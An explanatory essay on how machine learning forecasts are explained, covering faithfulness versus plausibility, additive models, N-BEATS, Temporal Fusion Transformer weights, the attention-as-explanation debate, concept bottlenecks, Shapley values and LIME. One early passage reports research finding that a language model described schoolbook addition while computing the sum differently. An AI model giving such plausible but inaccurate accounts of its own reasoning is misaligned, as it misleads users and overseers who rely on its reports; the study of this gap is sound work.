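# Machine learning forecasts that come with reasons, and what the reasons show about the model

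## What an explanation of a forecast can be about

A machine learning forecasting model is a program that has learned from past data to estimate something not yet known, such as next week's electricity demand or the chance that a pump will fail this month. Most such models return only a number. Some also return reasons, which may be a breakdown of the number into components, a list of the inputs that moved it most, a set of rules, or a written argument with sources. People want these reasons largely because they cannot follow how the model got from its input to its number. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. Reasons can make up for this opacity only if they are about the model, and often they are about something else.

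### Three questions about one forecast

Suppose a model returns a 70% chance that a country's central bank will cut its main interest rate by 31 March. Someone who reads this and asks "why?" could mean any of three things:

- Why might the bank cut the rate?
- Why did the model return 70% and not, say, 40%?
- Should I rely on the 70%, given that I have a mortgage to renew in April?

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Hempel separated two uses of "why". Someone who asks why planets move in ellipses already accepts that they do and wants an explanation. But someone who asks why a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic wants grounds for believing that it will. Asking why a bank will cut rates is a question of the second kind, and the grounds are facts about the bank and the economy. The model's 70% forecast of a cut is already known, and explaining it takes facts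 about the model's computation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, similarly notes that "explanation" in research on black boxes means an account of how the model works, not how the world works, and she considers the word misleading.

The grounds for expecting a cut can all be true without explaining why the model gave 70%. Inflation may be falling, for example, but the model may have computed its figure without using the inflation data, either from the price of interest-rate futures (contracts whose price reflects what traders expect the bank to do) or from how often the bank cut rates in past springs. A reader who knows only the grounds cannot predict what the model would return if inflation jumped tomorrow.

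Researchers have documented this gap in a language model, and describing the case requires a few basic terms. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. A language model is a neural network that works on text. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the kind behind today's chatbots as predicting each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Many of these models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and that text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

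Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarizes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. The researchers had the model add 36 and 59 and traced the computation through its activations. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which correctly explains why the sum is 95 but misdescribes how the model computed it. Anthropic suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, while it had to find its own way of doing them.

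The mismatch is clear, although the tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. Addition is very different from forecasting, but the suggested cause would apply to both. Language models learn from text that includes many arguments about interest rates, so a model could learn to write a good argument for a rate cut regardless of how it reaches its probability. Researchers have to test experimentally, case by case, whether written reasoning determines a forecast.

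Understanding a model also may not explain the event it forecasts. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) traces the difference between explaining and predicting to the fact that theories are about concepts, while statistical models use measurable stand-ins for them. A futures price can predict a rate cut very well without being any part of the bank's motive. A reader who fully understood a model that ran on futures prices would still know almost nothing about why the bank might cut.

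### What people object to in a black box

Rudin and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) both call a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if it is proprietary. People object to black boxes for more reasons than these two, and a remedy for one complaint may not address another.

The most basic complaint is that nobody knows how the model computes its output, which can be true even of people with complete access to it. Anthropic's engineers can print out every parameter and activation of Claude, yet Anthropic writes that the model performs billions of computations for each word and that its developers do not understand how it does most of what it does.

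A second complaint is that the computation would mean nothing to a specialist in the subject, even one who could follow it. *Position* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on neural networks that forecast time series, treats this as a separate form of opacity. It calls a model structurally opaque when people don't understand the mathematical and computational structure that produces the output, and semantically opaque when nobody can express the model's steps in the variables and inferences that domain experts use. Its example is an engineer who monitors industrial equipment with a network that predicts failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating (the temperature has passed a critical threshold), thermal stress (cumulative exposure to high temperatures) and degradation (the resulting wear). The network's hidden states are lists of activations,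 and an entry in them doesn't have to correspond to any of these concepts.

De Felice and colleagues call the two forms of opacity orthogonal, meaning that a model can have either one without the other. In their example, one model computes each new state by multiplying the previous one by a fixed table of numbers. Anyone who knows some algebra can follow every step, but the numbers in the state may not stand for anything an engineer recognises. A second model keeps separate, labelled values for temperature, thermal stress and degradation, and connects them through a dense neural network. The engineer can read every value but cannot see how one influenced another. The researchers argue that most explanation methods address structural opacity and leave users to translate the model's terms into their own. They therefore want designers to build models from the expert's own variables from the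 start.

Secrecy is a different kind of problem because a model's owner can choose to end it. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the 2018 California wildfires. If the company had published the model, outsiders could have tested it. But if the model was a large neural network, both of the other complaints would still have applied.

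Errors can also go unnoticed. Rudin mentions pollution models that rated highly polluted air as safe to breathe. Her more detailed example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, which people type in from a survey. If they mistype 1% of the entries, over half of all surveys will contain at least one mistake (about 73% if the mistakes are independent). The 1% is hypothetical, but she reports that typing errors seem to be common and have sometimes determined bail decisions. An explanation of the computation would not reveal such a mistake unless it also showed the input values.

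The last complaint comes from the person the forecast is about. *Open Forum's The Pursuit of Reasons in the Age of Algorithmic Authority*, an opinion essay, describes a hypothetical worker who loses his job because a model scored him "unreliable". He has no right to see how the model works, has no information on whether it is valid, and may not even know that his employer used one. The essay gives no real case, although Rudin does mention people whom the authorities wrongly denied parole. A true account of why workers in general turn out to be unreliable would not help this worker, who needs to know which facts about him the model used, whether they were correct, and how they affected his score.

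### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew on slightly earlier work to give the field the terms it now uses for this gap. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people.

One of their examples is a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, explains a model's decisions. For the rate cut, the generator would receive the question and the 70% figure and produce a sensible paragraph about inflation. Its training rewards resemblance to human explanations, and nothing ties the paragraph to the model's computation. It would write much the same paragraph if the 70% had come from a futures price or a random number generator. By contrast, a complete printout of the network's activations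 would record everything that happened in the computation, but nobody would find it convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge takes it to be the reasoning behind a recidivism score. They also conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, since anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness has to intervene on the model, for example by deleting the inputs that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

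An explanation can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produces them. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not. She considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations.

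Everyone accepts that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, but there is disagreement about how much unfaithfulness to tolerate. Rudin considers the problem nearly decisive in high-stakes settings, because if explanations match the model 90% of the time, a tenth of them are wrong and the user cannot trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg ask instead for a graded measure, which would show for which models, tasks or regions of input an explanation is faithful enough to use. A partial explanation seems worth having if the user can tell where it is wrong, but otherwise Rudin's conclusion looks right.

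*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) keeps the two terms and adds a third, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn not to rely on answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights don't show what the model used to reach its answers.

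### Whether to rely on the number

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's actual ability to do a stated job causes that trust. The test is whether the trust would change if the ability changed. If a much worse forecaster gave the same 70% with equally fluent paragraphs about inflation, some readers would believe it just as firmly. Their trust is unwarranted, even if the original forecast was good.

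According to the paper, warranted trust in a model can come from its reasoning or its record. Trust comes from the reasoning when the user understands the model's true process and it matches what she already thinks good reasoning on the subject looks like. This requires a faithful explanation and some knowledge of the subject, so a layperson may gain nothing from even a very simple model. Trust can also come from the record, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. This requires no explanation, but the value of the record depends on how the model was tested. The past questions have to resemble the new one, so a good record on elections is weak evidence that the model can forecast central bank decisions.

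For probabilities, the record has two standard measures. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply: of 200 events to which it gave 70%, about 140 should occur. The Brier score takes each forecast separately and squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For the 70% forecast:

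- the bank cuts: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- the bank does not cut: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

A single score shows very little, because a perfectly calibrated model will get 0.49 on three in ten of its 70% forecasts. Averages are more informative. If such events happen 70% of the time, a model that returns 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A model that returns 90% for the same events will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. Overconfidence therefore worsens the average score, and over many forecasts a model does best by reporting the true frequency.

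A model can be calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 30% of the events in a set happen, a model that returns 30% for every event is calibrated. Its average Brier score is 0.21, and a model that could pick out the likelier events would score better. Neither calibration nor the Brier score depends on the reasons given with a forecast.

### Four kinds of explanation

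Forecasting systems supply reasons in four main ways. Some models are readable, meaning simple enough for a person to follow the computation. A separate procedure, usually run after the forecast, can produce feature attributions, which are numbers for how far each input raised or lowered the result. Other systems derive the forecast from explicit rules, whose conditions a reader can check against the case. Finally, a language model can write a prose rationale, which usually discusses the event but which readers easily take for an account of the model.

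## Forecasting models designed to be readable

### Forecasts that are sums

The easiest forecasts to explain come from additive models, which compute a separate term for each input and add the terms up. Suppose a shop uses one to forecast how many customers will come in on a Monday that is also a public holiday:

- baseline: 100
- trend: +4
- weekday (Monday): −6
- public holiday: +12
- forecast: 100 + 4 − 6 + 12 = 110

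The list is the model's whole computation, so the explanation is exact and a reader can work out what the model would return in other cases. The same Monday without the holiday gives 98. If the term for Saturday is +9, a holiday Saturday gives 125.

Forecasters worked this way long before machine learning. Classical decomposition splits a past series into a slow trend, a pattern that repeats every week or year, and an irregular remainder. The forecaster then extends the trend and the pattern into the future. Generalized additive models accept other inputs and use curves where the shop's model has fixed amounts. A model of electricity demand might have one curve for the hour of the day and another for temperature. The temperature curve would fall as the cold eases and rise again once people switch on air conditioning. The fitting procedure estimates each curve from past data, and anyone can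 plot the curve and read off its term for a given day.

The word "generalized" means that the sum may pass through a fixed function at the end. A model of pump failure has to return a probability, so it might add its terms in log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. The explanation is still exact, but a term no longer stands for a fixed number of percentage points. A term of +1 raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%.

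Additive models are readable because they leave out interactions between inputs. The shop's model adds 12 for a holiday, whatever the weekday. If the effect of a holiday differs between Mondays and Saturdays, the model needs an extra term for the combination of holiday and weekday, and a model with hundreds of such terms is no longer easy to read.

Even an exact term is easy to misread, because its size depends partly on convention. The shop could lower the baseline by 10, to 90, and add 10 to every weekday term without changing any forecast, but Monday's term would then be +4 instead of −6. Software usually makes the weekday terms average zero, so that −6 means six customers fewer than on an average weekday.

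A term also isn't necessarily a cause. Suppose the shop has always run a discount on public holidays and the model has no input for discounts. The holiday term of +12 then includes the discount's effect. If the owner cancels the discount, the model will still forecast 110 and correctly show how that figure was calculated, but fewer people will come.

### N-BEATS: a neural network that fills in the terms

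In *N-BEATS*, Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019) kept the sum but had a neural network choose the terms. They wanted practitioners to be able to use the model's output much as they use the output of STL, a decomposition procedure from 1990. The model takes the recent past of a single series, typically two to seven times as long as the forecast period, and passes it through a chain of blocks.

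Each block contains four ordinary neural network layers, which turn the input into two short lists of coefficients. The block uses one list to build a partial forecast and the other to build a "backcast", its best reconstruction of the input. In the interpretable version of the model, a coefficient can only scale a curve that the designers fixed in advance.

For the trend blocks, the curves are low powers of time: 1, t, t² and perhaps t³, where t starts at 0 and approaches 1 at the end of the forecast. Take a 12-month forecast and suppose that the trend coefficients are 100, 8 and −4. In the seventh month t is 6/12, or 0.5, and the trend is

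100 + 8 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 103.

Low powers bend slowly, so whatever coefficients the network chooses, the result has to look like a trend.

The seasonality blocks use sine and cosine waves (a Fourier series), each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the forecast period. If the one-cycle cosine has a coefficient of 5 and all other coefficients are zero, the seasonal part in month seven is 5 × cos(2π × 0.5) = −5. The forecast for that month is 103 − 5 = 98.

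Subtraction keeps the two parts from doing the same work. After each block, the model subtracts the backcast from the block's input and passes on only the remainder:

- input to the next block = input to this block − this block's backcast
- forecast = sum of all the partial forecasts

Three trend blocks first remove what slow curves can fit, and three seasonality blocks then process what remains. As a control, Oreshkin and colleagues trained a generic version that learns its own curves. When they divided its blocks into two groups, either group could output trend, seasonality or a mixture. The parts are therefore recognisable because the curves are fixed.

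The final sum is as exact as the shop's, since 103 and −5 add up to 98, but a reader can't see how the network arrived at coefficients of 100, 8 and −4. With an additive model of electricity demand, an engineer can read the effect of two more degrees off the temperature curve. With N-BEATS, a change in last month's figure passes through several nonlinear layers and can alter every coefficient, and the only way to find out how is to run the model again.

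"Trend" here means a change that is slow compared with the forecast period. In a two-week forecast made in early December, a trend curve would fit the climb towards Christmas very well, though retailers would call that climb seasonal. Both sets of curves include a constant, so the formulas alone don't determine which part represents the overall level of the series.

N-BEATS uses only the series itself, so it can't explain a forecast by the weather or a holiday. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) extends it to outside variables and tests it on electricity prices. The extended model splits its forecast into trend, seasonality and a component for the outside variables. An analyst can see how much those variables contributed, although a network still computes that contribution. The paper reports an improvement of nearly 20% over the original N-BEATS.

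### The Temporal Fusion Transformer: weights in place of terms

*Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) presents a model for forecasters who have many kinds of input. The model takes fixed facts (which store this is), things known only for the past (customer numbers) and things known for the future (holiday dates). Its explanation is a set of weights from two places in the network.

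The variable-selection weights come near the start. For each time step, the network turns every input into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. One small subnetwork takes all these vectors together, along with the fixed facts, and computes a weight for each input. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Other subnetworks process each input's vector separately. The model then multiplies each processed vector by its weight and adds them up:

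combined vector = weight₁ × vector₁ + weight₂ × vector₂ + …

A later attention layer does something similar across time. Attention is a weighted average, and the model recomputes the weights for each forecast, so a forecast for next Friday can draw heavily on previous Fridays. Standard attention runs several copies, called heads, in parallel. Each head transforms the data in its own way before averaging, so a weight of 0.4 applies to different quantities in different heads, and the weights alone don't indicate how important a day was. Lim and colleagues made all the heads share one transformation. Averaging the heads then gives the same result as averaging their weights and applying them once, so a single table shows how much each past day counted.

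They report the weights for several datasets. In grocery sales, past sales had the largest median weight among the past inputs (0.324), while national holidays (0.220) and promotions (0.170) had the largest among the inputs known in advance. In electricity and road traffic, attention peaked at daily intervals. For the S&P 500 share index, the attention pattern moved far from its average around the 2008 financial crisis, which suggests that the weights could be used to detect when the model begins to treat the data differently.

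Both weighted averages exactly describe one step inside the network, but they don't break the forecast down into contributions. After variable selection, the combined vector passes through a recurrent network (one that works through the series in order and carries information forward), then the attention layer, then more nonlinear layers. A weight of 0.324 therefore doesn't mean that past sales supplied 32.4% of the forecast. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, object that these values only show which input affects the forecast. Since the weights are always positive, they can't show whether a holiday raised or lowered it.

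Some of the published results are reasons not to read the weights as importance. In the electricity data, the customer's identity number has a weight of 1.000. It is the only fixed input, and the weights within a group must sum to 1, so it would get that weight even if it were useless. In the grocery data, the day of the week has a weight of only 0.007 among the past inputs, yet the attention weights show a weekly pattern. The network may be picking up that pattern from the sales figures themselves. An input with a tiny weight can also influence the forecast indirectly, because every input helps determine the weights of all the others.

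People still read these weights as importance. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025), a study of water runoff into rivers, says explainability may be the model's key advantage and ranks the inputs by weight, with precipitation first and shortwave radiation second. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) also says the weights can be interpreted as feature importance. A hydrologist would expect precipitation to come first, but that shows only that the ranking is plausible.

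Lim and colleagues did intervene on the model, though for a different purpose. When they replaced the selection weights computed for each case with fixed ones, the loss on the model's 90th-percentile forecasts rose by about 4% on average. This is good evidence that adjusting the weights to each case improves accuracy, but it doesn't establish that the forecast depends more on inputs with larger weights.

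### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers who work on text had the same argument earlier in 2019. A common kind of text classifier used a recurrent network to produce one vector per word, averaged the vectors with attention weights, and computed its answer from the average. Papers often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reason for the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if such highlights were faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different answer.

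They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with one based on how much the output changed when they deleted a word, and another based on how sensitive the output was to a tiny change in the word's input (its gradient). They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For film reviews, attention scored about 0.37 against the gradients and 0.30 against deletion. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65. Their explanation is that a recurrent network mixes the whole text into every word's vector, so a large weight at the position of "waste" may not be a weight on the word "waste".

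They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the trained network alone. In one negative film review, where "waste" stood out, randomly shuffling the weights moved the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would keep the output almost the same (within 0.01 for the classification tasks), and for many texts they found weights close to the maximum possible distance away. Medical notes from patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away, and moving attention off those words did change the answer.

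Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but rejected the experiments with altered weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. The alternatives were also too easy to find, because a film review in the data has 179 words on average, and many different weighted averages of 179 vectors lead to the same yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that another possible explanation doesn't make the original one false.

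Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, restricted to classification with two possible answers:

- They forced all the weights to be equal. On one set of news articles, accuracy (F1, on a scale from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly doing anything there and the dataset could not settle the question. On the diabetes notes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. For some of the data they varied a lot, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found less striking.
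- They gave the weights to a much simpler model that handles each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the original model.
- They trained complete rival models to give the same answers as the original with different weights.

The rival models worked, and one matched the original's accuracy on film reviews even though its weights were, on average, more than half the maximum distance from the original's. But when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave weights from such rivals to the simple model, its score on the diabetes notes dropped to 0.503, and it also did badly on two of the other three datasets. They concluded that trained weights do carry some real information about which words matter, but conceded that people should hesitate to treat them as the one faithful account of a model's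 reasoning.

I̶n̶ short, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

Both papers found that a model can often reach the same answer with quite different weights. They disagree on whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. The weights are a clue to whether the model would have answered differently without a given input, but this still needs to be checked.

Neither paper tested forecasts, but the cause that Jain and Wallace suggested applies more to the Temporal Fusion Transformer's attention over time than to its variable-selection weights. The variable-selection weights act on each input before the recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring days, much as in the simpler text model. The attention acts after the mixing, so a large weight on last Friday may reflect information from the days around it.

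*CVTA* (2026) tests attention in a forecasting model. The researchers set the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and measured the change in squared error. They did the same with the three least attended variables and concluded that the weights were faithful. This is the right kind of test because it intervenes on the model. But it compares only the most and least attended variables, and because it measures error, it could miss a variable that changes individual forecasts without making them more or less accurate on average. The result also applies to only one model, tested by the people who built it.

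### Models built from a specialist's concepts

Even if the weights were perfectly faithful, De Felice and colleagues would still object that a clinician can't do much with knowing that "timestep 47" mattered, because she thinks in terms of events like the onset of tachycardia (an abnormally fast heartbeat). To remedy this semantic opacity, the researchers start from an existing design called the concept bottleneck.

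A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. It estimates the values of some named concepts from the raw input, and then computes its output from those values alone:

P(output, concepts | input) = P(output | concepts) × P(concepts | input)

The second stage has no access to the raw input, so everything that affects the output has to pass through the concepts. An expert can inspect the estimated concept values, correct one that looks wrong and see the revised output.

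A forecasting model also has to project its concepts forward in time. In the equipment-monitoring example, one component would estimate from the temperature readings whether the machine is overheating and how much thermal stress it has accumulated. A second would project the thermal stress forward, and a third would use the projected values to forecast failure.

De Felice and colleagues propose two conditions for the variables in such a model, both of which must hold at every time step with probability 1, given the observed data:

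- A variable that describes the present equals the expert's concept. The model's "overheating" is on exactly when the engineer would say that the machine is overheating.
- A variable that the model projects to the next step equals the expert's concept at that step. The model's "thermal stress" for tomorrow is the value that the engineer's own concept would give, based on the data so far.

The second condition has no counterpart in models that ignore time. Without it, a variable could keep the label "thermal stress" but come to represent something else as the model projects it further ahead. A forecast can meet both conditions and still be wrong, because the expert's concept depends only on the data so far, and the machine may later do something that neither she nor the model predicted.

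An expert can also state constraints on the relations between the variables, for example that more heat never reduces thermal stress. The model's rule for updating thermal stress must then satisfy them. N-BEATS is only partly constrained in this way. Its fixed curves constrain the shape of the forecast in terms that forecasters use, but the layers that set the coefficients have no such constraint.

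De Felice and colleagues suggest training a model of this kind by penalising errors in the final output, the current concepts and the projected concepts together. If an engineer then corrected the model's estimate of today's thermal stress, all the later estimates would change too.

Building such a model takes considerable work, because somebody has to label the concepts in the past data, possibly at every time step. De Felice and colleagues regard expert labels as the gold standard but suggest less laborious substitutes, such as labels from a language model or labels for only every few steps. If a language model supplies the labels, someone has to check that they match what the engineer means by thermal stress. Strict constraints on how the concepts interact can also severely limit what the model can learn.

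An incomplete list of concepts is harder to deal with. If failures also depend on vibration and the list omits it, the bottleneck discards that information and the forecasts become less accurate. Designers can add a side channel that carries extra information past the concepts, but the side channel is opaque. It can also carry information that belongs to the concepts, and then correcting a concept may have little effect on the output. De Felice and colleagues say that controlling this leakage over time is an open problem. Their proposal is a blueprint, supported by argument and by results from models that don't forecast.

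### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions, because an explanation of a black box can be wrong about the model. She warns that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm.

A black box may be more accurate than a readable model, and if it caught more pump failures, choosing the readable one would mean more broken pumps. Rudin denies that there has to be a trade-off between accuracy and readability, especially for data that come as meaningful, well-organised variables. De Felice and colleagues also call the trade-off overstated. They cite two examples from outside forecasting: concept bottleneck models that matched black boxes on tasks without a time dimension, and Steerling-8B, a concept-based language model reported in 2026 to match models trained on 2 to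 16 times as much data.

Recent forecasting papers give the reply some support. De Felice and colleagues accept that deep learning dominates the benchmarks, but they question whether its lead in high-stakes applications reflects real skill or overfitting to the test datasets. Kreuzer and colleagues describe the leading forecasting models as generally opaque. They credit recent progress mainly to transformers and to foundation models, which learn from large collections of time series before forecasting a new one.

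Older results point both ways. In the M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, the six entries that relied purely on machine learning finished 23rd or lower out of 60. N-BEATS later beat the winner on the same data. On the competition's error measure, where a simple seasonal benchmark scores 1, the scores were:

| Model | Error on M4 |
|---|---|
| Best purely statistical entry | 0.861 |
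| Competition winner (a hybrid) | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, interpretable | 0.798 |
| N-BEATS, generic | 0.797 |

Fixing the curves in advance barely reduced N-BEATS's accuracy here. It reduced accuracy slightly more on a set of tourism series, where the average percentage error was 18.97% with fixed curves and 18.47% without them.

However, these scores are for the median forecast of an ensemble of 180 models, not for a single model that a user could read. The median trend and the median seasonal part don't always add up to the median forecast. For example, if three models add trend and seasonal parts to forecast 100 + 5 = 105, 103 − 1 = 102 and 98 + 6 = 104, the median forecast is 104, but the median trend (100) and the median seasonal part (5) add up to 105. Even a single N-BEATS model would fall short of what Rudin asks for, because nobody can follow how it chooses its coefficients.

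Simpler methods did worse. The best purely statistical entry had an error about 8% higher than interpretable N-BEATS. Lim and colleagues compared methods on hourly electricity use. Exponential smoothing, a classical method that updates a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, had a loss of 0.102, compared with 0.055 for the Temporal Fusion Transformer. The accuracy lost by making a model readable in 2019 therefore depended heavily on the data and on how much of the model had to be readable.

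All these scores predate the large pretrained forecasting models, so they can't show whether a readable model would be as accurate as one. A user can compare the two on her own data. The shop could fit its additive model on data from before last year, run a pretrained model on the same history, and compare their errors on last year's customer counts. If the additive model is off by 9 customers a day and the pretrained one by 8, the owner may well prefer the forecast she can check by hand. If the errors are 9 and 4, she has a reason to use the opaque model and look for another way to find out what its forecasts depend on.

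## Feature attributions computed after the forecast

Someone who chooses an opaque model can still experiment on it by changing an input, running the model again and seeing how much the forecast changes. Feature attribution methods automate this experiment and credit each input with part of the change. Most of them don't need access to the model's internals, so they also work on a secret model if its owner lets people run it.

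Attribution scores come from runs of the model, so they are more likely to be faithful to it than a written explanation of why demand might rise. But a few scores can't include everything learned from those runs, and the methods differ in how they change the inputs and how they divide credit for the forecast among them.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose an electricity company's model forecasts demand of 120 megawatts in a town on a hot public holiday. For a mild working day it returns 100. An analyst who wants to know where the extra 20 comes from can also run the two cases in between:

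- neither feature known: 100
- temperature only: 112
- holiday only: 95
- both: 120

Here, a feature that is not "known" takes its ordinary value, so 95 is the forecast for a mild holiday. The holiday lowers the forecast by 5 in mild weather, perhaps because offices close, and raises it by 8 in hot weather, perhaps because people run air conditioning at home. The holiday's share of the 20 therefore depends on which feature the analyst adds first.

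The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every possible order. For a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Two inputs have only two orders, so each counts half:

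- temperature: ½ × (112 − 100) + ½ × (120 − 95) = +18.5
- holiday: ½ × (95 − 100) + ½ × (120 − 112) = +1.5

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of methods called SHAP on the Shapley value formula. They showed that among attributions that explain a forecast as a sum of input scores, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores account for the whole forecast, an absent input gets no credit, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

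The proof leaves open what it means for an input to be unknown. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) averages the model's forecasts over cases that share the known values, rather than using ordinary values for the unknown inputs. This can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only temperature, most holidays in the data were hot, and its forecasts average 100 over all days and 106 over holidays. On a holiday, the holiday input gets +3, the average of 6 (if it becomes known before temperature) and 0 (if it becomes known after).

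### Different models with the same scores

The holiday's +1.5 is the average of two effects, −5 on a mild day and +8 on a hot one. An additive model could instead forecast 100 for a mild working day, 118.5 for heat alone, 101.5 for a holiday alone and 120 for both. Its attributions for the hot holiday would also be +18.5 and +1.5, but it would forecast 101.5 for a mild holiday, where the company's model forecasts 95. An analyst who has only the attributions can't tell which model produced them.

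A score of zero can be just as misleading. If the company's model returned 117 for the hot holiday, the holiday's credit would be ½ × (−5) + ½ × 5 = 0, even though the holiday moves the forecast by five megawatts in either kind of weather.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable under fairly weak assumptions. Their theorem concerns inputs that vary continuously, so it formally covers temperature but not a yes-or-no holiday. It makes one assumption about the attribution method and one about the models:

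- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the forecast and the average forecast for some baseline. Linear means that if a model is the sum of smaller models, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- The class of possible models is moderately rich, so that a model can behave one way near today's input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

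SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input.

The theorem is about a user who sees only the attributions and wants to infer how the model behaves near the actual input. Suppose she wants to know whether the forecast would rise or fall if the day were slightly warmer. Any rule that answers "rise" with at least 80% probability for every model whose forecast would rise will do the same for some model whose forecast would fall. The rule therefore can't guarantee better results than random guessing.

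Two models with temperature as their only input show why. Both return 100 at the baseline of 20°C and 120 at today's 30°C:

- The steady model adds 2 megawatts per degree and returns 122 at 31°C.
- The peaked model climbs by 3 per degree to 124 at 28°C, then falls by 2 per degree and returns 118 at 31°C.

Temperature gets a score of +20 in both. As *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes, Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs for the inputs that the calculation uses. Here those inputs are 20°C and 30°C, so the output at 31°C does not affect the score.

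The theorem rules out a guarantee across all such models, but attributions can still be informative about a particular one. It does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. The problem also occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues report results close to random guessing on eight datasets. People still read the scores in a way that the theorem shows is unreliable. For example, *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* says that a positive attribution means that a feature generally increases the model's risk estimate, which would be wrong for the peaked model at 30°C.

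### Local surrogates and counterfactuals

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, addresses the local question. It generates many inputs near the actual one, runs the model on them, and fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the results, giving closer inputs more weight. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation. For the peaked model at 30°C, test temperatures within one degree give a slope of −2, which correctly predicts 118 at 31°C. Temperatures spread evenly over ten degrees on either side, with equal weights, give a slope of about −0.24, as if temperature hardly mattered. Both lines are the best fits to their test points, so the explanation depends on the neighbourhood someone chooses. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, object that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so importance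 came to mean whatever the algorithm computes.

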